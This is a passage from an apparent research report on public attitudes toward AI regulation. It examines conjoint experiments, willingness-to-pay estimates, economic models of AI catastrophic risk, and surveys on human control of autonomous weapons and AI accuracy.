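Comparisons between groups need more caution because some groups answer less consistently than others. When Clayton and colleagues recalculated the differences between groups in the eight studies, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, 53% of Indians failed the attention check, compared with 38% of Britons. Differences in attention may therefore explain part of the gap between those countries on safety. That explanation is weaker for China, where only 31% failed.

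### Naming a goal and stating a loss

Respondents in the seven-country experiment learned what each regulation was meant to strengthen but not what it would cost. Someone might choose safety because they would give up some innovation for it, or because they expect companies to innovate without a regulation's help. In terms of the value-and-cost model, the experiment compares the value of two goals, but respondents have to make their own assumptions about the cost, *c*. The wording may also have slightly favored safety, since the safety purpose mentioned people and harms while the innovation purpose mentioned only technology.

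An earlier conjoint experiment, reported in Ehret's *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (2022), gave AI systems specific economic consequences. In 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, Ehret surveyed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India. Each respondent saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the authorities should prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven ways, including whether they threatened the jobs of people like the respondent, created new jobs, took personal data without consent, discriminated, or made decisions that nobody could understand.

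The table shows how much four of these features changed the chance that people would prohibit an algorithm, in percentage points:

| Country | High risk of unemployment | Creates jobs | Takes data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3 | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 | +4 |
| India | +7 | −7 | +8 | +2 |

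(India's figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.)

People in every country were more willing to prohibit algorithms that threatened jobs and less willing to prohibit those that created them. Objections to privacy violations and discrimination varied more between countries and were strongest in Germany. The study averaged fewer than 200 respondents per country, so many of the differences between countries are uncertain. Several of the smaller effects, such as those of discrimination in China and India, could be due to chance.

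Ehret then combined the effects to predict how people would treat certain kinds of algorithm. One algorithm takes data without consent, discriminates, weighs people against money and is impossible to understand, but it creates jobs and threatens none. Germans would prohibit it more often than the average algorithm in the experiment. An algorithm with the opposite profile respects users but destroys jobs and creates none. Germans would prohibit it less often than average, while people in the other four countries would prohibit it about as often as the average algorithm.

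Ehret concludes that ethical problems vastly outweigh economic benefits. But the ethically bad algorithm had four bad features to set against two economic ones, so it had an advantage in numbers. The experiment also didn't say how many jobs were at stake. An algorithm that created a million jobs might have survived a privacy violation that sank one creating a hundred. This is why the size of one effect can't serve as an exchange rate for another. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint experiment on recruitment, warns readers of this explicitly. (If one of the features is a price, researchers can estimate what people would pay for the others.)

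Ehret's respondents also had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, even if they would have allowed both. The results therefore show which algorithms people would ban first, but not how many they would ban. In later conjoint experiments on military systems and social care, human control itself came with drawbacks.

### When the average and the majority disagree

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) prove in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that a positive AMCE can indicate the opposite of what the majority wants, even if everyone answers rationally and makes no mistakes. They therefore object to political scientists' common reading of a positive AMCE as a sign that most people prefer the feature.

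The reason is that the AMCE combines how many people prefer a feature with how much it matters to them. Suppose 40% of the public wants AI rules to aim at safety and always chooses on that basis. The other 60% would rather have innovation but care more about who the regulator is, so they consider the aim only when both proposals have the same regulator. When a safety proposal faces an innovation proposal, they choose like this:

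| Group | Choose safety, same regulator | Choose safety, different regulators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety comes first (40%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Regulator comes first (60%) | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone | 40% | 70% | 55% |

Safety wins 55% of the contests and has a positive average marginal component effect (AMCE), but it would lose a referendum on the aim alone by 60% to 40%.

Defenders of the method answer that people seldom vote on one feature alone. They choose between bills or candidates that combine many features, and a preference too weak to change anyone's choice has little political effect, however many people share it. Most people might prefer an AI law with a short name, and a conjoint would correctly show that this hardly matters. In an election between two candidates, the AMCE is also useful as a measure of how much a candidate's expected share of the vote changes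 when one feature changes. Defenders also point out that any average effect has the property that Abramson and his colleagues describe. For example, a drug can lengthen the average patient's life while shortening the lives of most patients.

Both sides are right about different questions. A party writing a manifesto needs to know which positions will change votes, and the AMCE is a good guide to that. The claim that "most people prefer safety to innovation" is about a majority, so it needs other evidence. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* tells readers that neither its AMCEs nor its marginal means are majority preferences.

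Under this objection, safety's 61% win rate against innovation in the seven-country experiment could mean that anywhere from about 38% to 100% of people prefer safety. The share would be about 38% if those people always chose safety, and everyone else preferred innovation but cared more about the other two features. Those features are identical in a quarter of the contests between safety and innovation, so the second group would choose innovation there. In the rest, it would choose safety about half the time, or in about three of every eight contests overall. It is also possible that everyone prefers safety, but too weakly for it always to decide their choice.

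The experiment contains a much better test, though. In one pair out of seven, the proposals differed only in their aim, giving about 18,000 direct choices between safety and innovation. Apart from random answers, the share choosing safety in those pairs is the share who prefer it when everything else is equal. In the invented example, it would be 40%, showing directly that only a minority prefers safety. Lundgren and Tallberg don't report this figure separately, but they could easily calculate it. Most conjoint experiments have too many features for such pairs to come up often.

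In the United States, forced-choice questions in other surveys make it unlikely that only a minority favors safety. Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, with no other features to weigh, and safety rules won by 71 points. The conjoint also found a clear advantage for safety in Brazil and South Africa, but this report has no equally direct question for either country.

### Hypothetical choices and real votes

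A respondent who picks a proposal in a survey doesn't have to live with it. Hainmueller, Yamamoto and Dominik Hangartner tested whether this matters in a 2015 study of Swiss citizenship votes. Some Swiss towns used to decide citizenship applications by secret ballot, after sending voters a leaflet describing each applicant. The researchers could therefore estimate how an applicant's country of origin, education and other traits affected real votes. They then showed Swiss respondents invented applicants with the same kinds of traits, using several survey designs.

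The design in which people compared two applicants side by side came closest to the real votes. On average, its estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the actual effects. Clayton and colleagues cite the study as evidence that conjoint results carry over well to real decisions.

That is impressive support for the method, because people might hesitate to admit in a survey that they would reject foreigners. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Swiss voters knew little about most applicants beyond what was in the leaflet, so the survey could give respondents almost all the same information. A vote on an AI law would follow a campaign in which companies, unions and politicians argued about its effects. "Strengthen technological innovation" is also much vaguer than an applicant's nationality, and people might react differently once they saw the law itself.

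### Whether choosing changes priorities

Working through a series of trade-offs might change what people think is important, in which case a conjoint would partly create the preferences it measures. Results from the seven-country experiment hint at this. Compared with the first subject people saw, their preference for government over firms was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average across all three was only 2.9 points, government must have had almost no advantage in the first. The preference for safety did not change significantly. People may already have had a view about safety but formed one about the regulator during the experiment.

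A trial registered in March 2026 will test whether having to make trade-offs changes how people rate the aims of an AI system. In *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (2026), An and Zhu plan to survey 2,000 people about AI systems that manage road traffic. Everyone will first rate the importance of traffic efficiency, traffic safety and the privacy of personal data from 1 to 9. A random group of 1,800 will then make two choices between systems that differ in how much they improve traffic flow, how safe they are and what data they collect. The other 200 will read a neutral description of AI traffic management. Everyone will then rate the three aims again.

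If the two groups' ratings change differently, facing the trade-offs is probably the cause, though making choices is also more engaging than reading a description, and that could have its own effect. With only 200 people in the control group, the trial could miss differences smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also includes only two choices, compared with nine in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. The trial is due to end on December 31, 2026.

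The title suggests that people may rate privacy as less important after seeing that protecting it could mean more congestion or accidents. If so, ratings of privacy would depend on whether pollsters asked before or after describing the trade-offs. Fathom asked respondents to rate twenty principles before mentioning any trade-offs, which would tend to produce higher ratings.

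## Willingness to pay for safer or more accountable AI

A person's *willingness to pay* (WTP) for something is the most they would give up to get it. In the value-and-cost model, this is *v* measured in money. Researchers estimate WTP either by asking people to vote on a policy at a stated price or by including price as a feature in a conjoint experiment.

### Votes at different prices

In *contingent valuation*, researchers describe a policy and ask each person whether they would accept it at a randomly chosen price. Most people find it easier to say whether they would pay $50 than to name the most they would pay.

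Suppose a survey describes a law that requires independent testing of AI systems, with a yearly tax to fund it. Three random groups see different amounts, and 70% vote yes at $10, 50% at $50 and 30% at $150. Because the groups are random, the 20-point drop between $10 and $50 implies that about 20% of people value the law at somewhere between those amounts. Counting everyone at the bottom of their range gives a lower bound for the average:

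| Value of the law to the person | Share of people | Counted as | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| $10 to $50 | 20% | $10 | $2 |
| $50 to $150 | 20% | $50 | $10 |
| $150 or more | 30% | $150 | $45 |
| **Everyone** | **100%** | | **$57** |

The true average could be much higher, because nobody saw a price above $150. If the top 30% would pay $500 on average, the lower bound rises to $162.

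Median willingness to pay is only $50, since half of voters say yes at that price. A tax of $55 would probably lose a referendum, even though mean willingness to pay is above $55. Economists use the mean to weigh costs and benefits, but a politician needs the median to judge whether the tax would pass.

### Prices from choices

In a conjoint with a price, a statistical model gives each feature a coefficient for how much it adds to or subtracts from an option's appeal. Suppose independent testing has a coefficient of 0.6 and each extra dollar a month has a coefficient of −0.03. Then:

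- WTP = −(feature coefficient / price coefficient) = −(0.6 / −0.03) = $20 a month

A $20 price increase lowers a product's utility by 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which exactly offsets the appeal of the testing. In the usual logit model, 57% of people would choose the tested product over an otherwise identical untested one if the tested product cost $10 more, 50% if it cost $20 more, and 43% if it cost $30 more.

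Careless answers distort a willingness-to-pay estimate less than they distort a marginal mean. The estimate is a ratio of two coefficients, and random mistakes shrink both by about the same proportion, so their effects largely cancel out. The greater risk is that respondents give too little attention to prices they will never have to pay. If that halved the price coefficient from −0.03 to −0.015, the estimate would double from $20 to $40.

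### What makes a stated price credible

Respondents first need a concrete policy, because they can't say what "keeping AI under human control" is worth without knowing what would change. They also need a *payment vehicle*, a believable way of paying, such as a tax or a subscription. Finally, they need to believe that their answer might affect what happens.

A referendum on a tax has an advantage over a request for donations. If the majority decides and everyone then has to pay, people have good reason to vote yes only when the policy is worth more to them than the tax. With donations, someone who wants the policy can promise money to get it started, then leave others to pay.

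Researchers who study products can go further and hold a real sale. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least what it cost the researchers to provide that assistant could buy it at that cost, and the others bought nothing.

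The bid decides whether a person buys but not what they pay, so their best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Suppose a subscription is worth $5 to someone. If they bid $8 and the price is $7, they pay $2 more than it is worth to them. If they bid $3 and the price is $4, they miss the chance to buy it for $1 less than it is worth to them. Researchers can't sell a law this way, so surveys about public policy depend on respondents taking the vote seriously.

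### A price for less gun violence

*Valuing the benefits of reducing firearm violence in the United States* (Cook, Jeuland and Ludwig, 2025) applied contingent valuation to a public risk. In the summer of 2022, 660 adults from NORC's probability-based panel voted on a package of state policies. Each respondent read that the package would reduce gun violence by either 20% or 40% and raise their taxes by $75, $200, $500 or $1,200 a year, with both figures chosen at random. People who voted yes then saw double the tax increase, and everyone else saw half. Before voting, respondents read a reminder that their budgets were limited and answered a question that checked whether they understood the proposal.

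Cook and colleagues estimate that the average household would pay $744 a year for a 20% reduction in gun violence, or $97.6 billion nationally. Support fell as the price rose. People were more willing to pay if they expected to become victims or considered gun violence a serious problem in their community. These patterns suggest that respondents were considering the proposal and its price.

The size of the estimate is less certain. The simplest regression of the first votes implies that about 42% of people would support the 20% reduction at $75, 32% at $500 and 20% at $1,200. Applying the lower-bound method to those shares gives an average of about $315, or $41 billion nationally. The $744 figure also uses the follow-up votes and assumes that willingness to pay follows a lognormal curve, in which every household values the reduction at more than zero and a few value it very highly. Adding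 up the costs of deaths and injuries instead gives $47 billion.

The researchers put the median willingness to pay at $364 and warn that a referendum with a $744 tax would fail. In response to an ordinary poll question in the same survey, 74% wanted stricter gun control, yet the regression implies that fewer than half would vote for the 20% reduction even at the lowest first price. The package differs from "stricter gun control", so price may not explain the whole gap.

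### Hypothetical bias, scope and protest answers

*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the payment or choice is real. In 2005, the economist James Murphy and his colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared hypothetical with actual payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, but some much larger ratios raised the average to about 2.6. A survey estimate can therefore be slightly too high or several times too high, and the survey alone isn't enough to tell which.

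One remedy for overstated willingness to pay is to warn respondents about it. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) did this in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, which surveyed 2,667 Swedes about measures to protect cyclists and pedestrians. They also asked respondents how certain they were of their answers. Those who said 8 or more out of 10 stated lower amounts, which suggests that less certain respondents were inflating the average.

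Another problem is that people often state about the same amount for a large benefit as for a small one. In an Exxon-funded experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

The Swedish researchers found the same *insensitivity to scope* for human safety. Half of their respondents read that each measure would reduce the risk of an accident by 10%, and the rest read 50%. The survey also gave the reductions as numbers of accidents in a city of 10,000 people, where halving the risk would mean 10 serious accidents a year instead of 20. The group offered the larger reduction would pay 0.3 Swedish kronor a month less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since the 50% reduction prevents five times as many accidents,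 the value per accident prevented is about five times higher in the 10% group.

Andersson Järnberg and colleagues found that respondents would pay much more for better bicycle lights than for a phone app that warned drivers, although the stated effect on risk was the same. They suggest that people may have been valuing the measure itself instead of the reduction in risk. Respondents may not have believed the app would work. A survey about AI safeguards could easily have the same problem, because few people know what a model evaluation or a shutdown mechanism does.

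The result for gun violence was better but still ambiguous. Doubling the reduction from 20% to 40% raised the average amount people were willing to pay by only a fifth, from $744 to $891. People may value the first improvements most or be unable to afford twice as much, or their answers may not have fully accounted for the size of the reduction (partial insensitivity to scope).

A *protest answer* is a refusal to pay by someone who values the benefit but objects to the question or the method of payment. For a 50% reduction in risk, 20% of Swedish respondents would pay nothing for better bicycle lights and 54% would pay nothing for the app. When the researchers excluded people who said, for example, that taxes were already high enough or that the question didn't feel real, an apparent preference for a publicly funded app over a privately bought one was no longer statistically significant.

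Deciding who counts as a protester is hard. The researchers also removed people who thought a measure would have no effect, but that is a good reason to pay nothing for it. An AI survey would face the same difficulty with someone who says that technology companies should pay, because that person may value safety highly and would still vote against the tax.

Answers in the Swedish survey also depended heavily on context. Each person valued four measures, and the amount they said they would pay fell by about 10 kronor a month between the first question and the fourth, a large drop given that averages were typically between 8 and 19 kronor. People who thought the survey would influence policy stated about 8 kronor more than those who didn't. They may have taken the questions more seriously, or people who are keen on road safety may also be more hopeful that surveys influence policy.

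### The NOAA panel and later guidance

The bird experiment was part of a legal and scientific fight over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska. If contingent valuation was sound, a court could make an oil company pay for harm to places that most Americans would never visit. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was writing rules for assessing such damage, and it asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method was reliable.

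In 1993, the panel concluded that a well-designed survey could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court. It advised researchers to:

- interview a probability sample, preferably face to face
- ask for a yes-or-no vote at a stated price
- ask what people would pay, not what compensation they would accept
- remind them of their budgets and of alternatives to what they were buying
- let them decline to vote, and ask them to explain their votes
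- choose the more conservative design when in doubt

The panel would also reject a survey whose answers responded too little to the size of the damage.

*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (2017), by Robert Johnston and colleagues, updated this advice. It covers choice experiments as well as contingent valuation, and policy decisions as well as lawsuits. It puts more emphasis on whether respondents think their answers have consequences, and doesn't treat face-to-face interviews as the standard for every study. Cook and colleagues cite it as their guide to best practice. They conducted most of their interviews online but kept the yes-or-no vote, the budget reminder and the test for scope.

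Under the newer guidance, researchers also have more room to ask what compensation people would accept. This matters for AI because asking people to pay to avoid a danger implies that the company creating the danger has a right to do so. Someone who thinks they have a right to be safe might demand $1,000 to accept a risk that they would pay only $100 to remove. The NOAA panel preferred the payment question because it gives lower, more cautious estimates, but that doesn't determine who should have to pay.

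### What users would pay for in an AI product

Most studies that put a price on responsible AI concern products, not laws. An early example is *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022), a conjoint experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 Germans. Participants placed some value on an assistant that could explain its decisions, but a minor increase in cost cancelled this out. They hardly cared about energy efficiency. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes a Japanese study in which transparency influenced choices more than any other feature, although high prices still put people off.

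König and colleagues conclude that consumer demand is unlikely to bring about explainable and sustainable AI, so regulation has to. People who won't pay for something as consumers may still support a law that makes everyone pay for it, if everyone benefits. Suppose a million people use an assistant, and each one who switches to a greener version pays $1 and gives every user a benefit worth a thousandth of a cent. Nobody gains by switching alone, but if a law made them all switch, each would pay $1 and receive benefits worth $10. Low willingness to pay in a product study is therefore weak evidence about support for a law, especially one that protects the public from a shared danger.

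Privacy is easier to study because the buyer gets most of the benefit. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American AI users from the opt-in panel Prolific in June 2026. Six times, each person chose one of two hypothetical subscription plans or neither. The plans varied in price and in whether people would review conversations, whether the company would train AI on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content.

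| Feature | Estimated value per month |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviews conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value users placed on keeping human reviewers out rose to $15.24. These reviewers are strangers reading private chats, not people supervising an AI's decisions. The result still matters for accountability because a company might want staff to check conversations for dangerous misuse. Some users would apparently pay to avoid that, although they might have answered differently if the survey had given safety as the reason for the review.

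The ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. If respondents gave too little weight to price, all three estimates would be too high by the same factor, but their order would stay the same. Zou, who works at the firm Profound, therefore describes the estimates as relative valuations, not market prices. The calculation also excludes choices of "neither", so it covers only trade-offs among people willing to take one of the plans. Only 25% of ChatGPT users and 12% of Gemini users in the survey paid for any personal subscription.

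More than 80% of the users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Hypothetical bias is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and people can't easily buy protection from a practice they don't know about.

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with real money. They gave 610 people the chance to earn more by letting an AI system use their personal data. The data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then make them a worse offer. Participants later bid for a label guaranteeing no leak in a second round, under rules like those in *PRISM-X*.

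On average, people bid more than the label was worth in expected earnings. This is good evidence that some users will pay for a verified guarantee, and it doesn't rely on hypothetical answers. But the stakes were tiny, since a leak could lower the algorithm's offer by at most $1. Some participants may have bid extra because they disliked leaks in themselves, or because they misunderstood the bidding rules. Vagueness about the risk also seems to matter. In the first part of the experiment, the privacy threat reduced use of the AI when participants knew only that the chance of a leak was between 10% and 50%, but not when they knew it was 30%.

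In *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment* (2026), 533 Australians chose between AI systems for planning cancer treatment. They preferred systems that a clinician oversees to fully autonomous ones, and would pay about US$79 more for that oversight. Respondents fell into four groups with different priorities, so the average may not describe many individual patients. It also reflects the value people place on protecting their own health, so it is a poor guide to what they would pay for human supervision of AI in general.

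### Catastrophic risk has a calculated price, not a surveyed one

No published survey appears to have soundly measured what people would pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The large dollar figures in this debate come from economic models.

The best-known is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025), he starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US government agencies use when they assess safety rules. This figure describes how people trade money for small changes in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones applies the same value to a larger risk:

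- value of avoiding a 1% risk of death = 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year of US economic output per person (around $85,000), but it covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones suggests that if the danger arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income each year to reduce it could be justified.

How much to spend on AI safety also depends on how effectively the spending reduces risk. In Jones's model, the ideal ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: how responsive the risk is to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the ideal ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. His main scenario assumes that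 spending is more effective, and the ideal amount rises to 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the ideal amount is zero.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting in the public's interest would give up at least 70% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

These calculations are arguments about what people should be willing to pay, given how they value their lives in other decisions. They can't show that the public would agree. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death might be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk. Jones's full model allows for this by making each further dollar harder to give up. They might also think that the risk from AI is far below 1%, or that the spending wouldn't reduce it.

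A survey would need to address those beliefs and strictly test whether people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk. Suppose one group votes on a law that lowers the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and another votes on a law that lowers it from 2% to 1.9%. By Jones's simple calculation, these laws are worth $100,000 and $10,000 per person. If both groups would pay $100 on average, as the Swedish results suggest could happen, their answers would imply that a life is worth $10,000 in the first group and $100,000 in the second, and neither figure would be a sensible basis for policy.

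The votes could still be useful even if the survey failed to put a price on the risk. If 60% supported a specific testing law with a $50 tax and 35% supported it with a $200 tax, a legislator would learn something about how much tax voters would accept.

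## Human control when it costs accuracy, lives or time

Eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that AI should stay under human control, but they did not have to say which decisions they meant or what they would give up. Experiments on weapons, medicine and public services specify both. In several, many people stop insisting on human control once they read that the AI makes fewer mistakes.

### Four kinds of human control

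Polls use "human control" for at least four arrangements, which have different costs:

- A person approves each decision before it takes effect. This takes time on every decision.
- A person can overrule the system. This takes less time, but someone has to notice the mistakes.
- A person can shut the system down. This costs little from day to day, but everyone who relies on the system loses it when someone uses the switch, including after a false alarm.
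- A person can understand the reasons for a decision. Designers may then have to use a simpler system, which is sometimes less accurate.

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims a day, and a person needs five minutes to check one. Checking every decision would take about 833 hours of work a day, or 104 people on eight-hour shifts. If staff checked only the 1% of decisions that applicants appealed, one person could nearly do it. Someone could reasonably want people to be able to overrule the system without wanting them to approve every decision.

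The 86% of likely voters who wanted a guaranteed off switch were asked only about shutdown. None of the experiments below tests shutdown, or whether people would accept delays to keep human control. Participants mostly judge who should make a decision, or whether anyone needs to be able to explain it.

### Military need and opposition to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports an international Ipsos poll in which 63% of women and 60% of men opposed such weapons. Two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line. Human Rights Watch wants a ban, and such results could help its legal case because the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

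In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes an experiment he designed to test how firm this opposition was. One group of Americans got no context. Others read about situations in which the weapons would protect US troops, or were told whether the weapons were more effective than the alternatives. With no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% weren't sure. Support was significantly higher when the description made the weapons seem more necessary.

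Support for autonomous weapons also seemed to depend on what rivals were doing. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. The student newspaper gives no figures, so it's unclear how many people changed their answers. It also reports that framing the question around costs and benefits instead of morality raised support, even when respondents read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. If so, part of the change came from the framing rather than from any military advantage.

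Charli Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, criticized the experiment in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She argued that Horowitz had given people reasons to support the weapons but no reasons to oppose them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. In her view, the best measure of public conscience is what people say before anyone prompts them. She also pointed out that 50% were still opposed after reading the favorable descriptions. (That is slightly more than the 48% with no context, so the two figures probably come from different questions.)

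Horowitz replied that he was testing whether context changes opinions, not measuring the public conscience. He had left out descriptions of inferior weapons because Carpenter had shown that people were already opposed. If people had stayed opposed when the weapons were described favorably, that would have been strong evidence that their opposition was firm.

Horowitz's design is more useful than Carpenter's for finding out what people would give up. But it tested arguments on only one side, so it shows that opposition can fall, not where it would settle after a public debate. Horowitz also noted that questions like Carpenter's have a problem, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose an autonomous one whatever they think of human control.

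### Choosing between two drones

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, avoids that problem by making people choose between two weapons. In June 2022, it surveyed 999 Americans from Prolific about a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one whose computer program did. Both drones kept the troops out of danger but could hit civilians by mistake.

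One randomly assigned group got no information about that risk. Each of the other groups read that data from earlier operations showed the risk to be equal, somewhat higher with the human pilot, or much higher with the human pilot. In the group with no information, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The figures in the other rows are approximate and derived from the odds ratios between the groups.

| Stated risk of hitting civilians | Chose the human pilot | Chose the autonomous drone |
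|---|---|---|
| None stated | 93% | 7% |
| Equal | 87% | 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the human pilot | 39% | 61% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | 34% | 66% |

The 93% overstates how many people would sacrifice anything for human control, because many also thought the human pilot was safer. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the version with no risk information and, on average, put the risk of hitting the wrong target at 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. In the value-and-cost model, the cost *c* of human control was negative for people who thought the human pilot was safer.

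When the risks were equal, that advantage was gone, and about 87% still chose the pilot. So most people valued human control for its own sake, but a modest difference in risk was enough to change the choice of about half the public.

Between the last two rows, support for the human pilot fell by only about five points despite a much larger risk, and even that drop could easily be chance with roughly 200 people in each group. If the value people place on human control followed a bell curve, support should have fallen much further. The public may therefore contain one large group with a mild preference for human control and another, about a third of the total, that would keep it at almost any level of risk.

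People's stated reasons for opposing autonomous weapons were poor predictors of what changed their choices. In the Ipsos poll, about 53% of opponents said the weapons would be unaccountable. But Rosendorf and colleagues found no significant effect from telling one group that military officers would be held responsible for unlawful killings. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought legal responsibility would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone than for a piloted one, but those respondents were no more likely than others to prefer the piloted drone.

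That doesn't quite rule out accountability as a reason. The sentence about officers applied to the whole strike, whichever drone the commander used, so people may still have seen a difference in accountability between the two drones.

The effect of risk also appears outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes a preregistered follow-up in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, although overall support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the original result probably didn't depend on the targets being insurgents.

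### Agreeing with the principle and accepting the weapon

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from satellite image analysis to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

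The fully autonomous system got the lowest average rating in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). People were less comfortable with it than with AI that suggests attacks to humans, but on average they did not reject it. These ratings don't show that opposition has fallen since the 2020 Ipsos poll, because the new question described a defensive system and asked how appropriate it was.

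The survey also included statements similar to AI principles, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement with these statements was almost unrelated to people's average rating of the six uses. People who agreed more strongly did tend to rate the fully autonomous system lower, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted that rating over four times as strongly.

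People who saw more risks from AI were, surprisingly, more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may consider AI powerful and want their own country to have it. But some respondents may also have given high ratings to everything, which would create a positive link between perceived risk and support. It would also hide part of any negative link between the principle and support for military AI.

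The questions about military AI didn't mention any downside to keeping people involved. But the answers do show that a person's general belief about human control does little to predict which systems they will accept. Jungherr and colleagues also point out that having a person formally "in the loop" isn't enough if that person can't understand what the system is doing or step in when it goes wrong. Someone who has seconds to approve each target may be approving it in name only.

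### How much accuracy makes up for full autonomy

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, compared human control with accuracy across several uses of AI. In October 2022, they ran a conjoint experiment with 1,008 Americans from Lucid, the weaker panel in the research on yes-saying. Each person read about several invented systems, which varied in four ways:

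- the use: cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation
- who was in control: a human, a machine with no human oversight, or a mixture in which control could switch between them
- precision: correct 85%, 90% or 99% of the time
- who regulated it: government agencies, private industry, or individual and community users

Respondents rated their support for each system from 1 to 5. Replacing human control with full autonomy lowered support by 0.13 points. Raising precision from 85% to 90% increased support by 0.12 points, and raising it to 99% increased support by 0.39. So, on average, people supported a fully autonomous system with 90% precision about as much as a human-controlled one with 85%, and they supported a fully autonomous system with 99% precision more than either.

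All the features together explained about 2% of the variation in support, so a person's general attitude to AI probably mattered much more than who was in control. The estimates average over all five uses, so they would not show whether human control mattered much more for surgery than for social media.

Mixed control was more popular than full autonomy. It was no more popular than full human control, although Kreps and colleagues suggest in their discussion that it was. These results fit a public that wants a person to be able to step in but doesn't need that person to do everything.

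The "trust paradox" in the title is that people support using AI systems more than they trust them, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was just as large when a human had full control, so it isn't good evidence that people accept machines they would rather have humans control. People may rate "trust" lower than "support", or they may accept some risk from any new technology because they expect it to be useful.

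### Wanting reasons and wanting the right answer

The best evidence on civilian uses concerns whether people can understand an AI's decisions. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, run between 2019 and 2021. Participants first rated, for various AI systems, how important it was that the system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". In samples matched to the American and British populations on age, sex and ethnicity, the average rating was about 3.7 out of 5, above the midpoint, "moderately important".

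People wanted explanations most when the stakes were high, as in decisions about parole. They also wanted explanations more when an AI was giving out something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage. Whether the AI made the decision itself or only advised a person made no significant difference, so people don't seem to want explanations just as a substitute for human approval.

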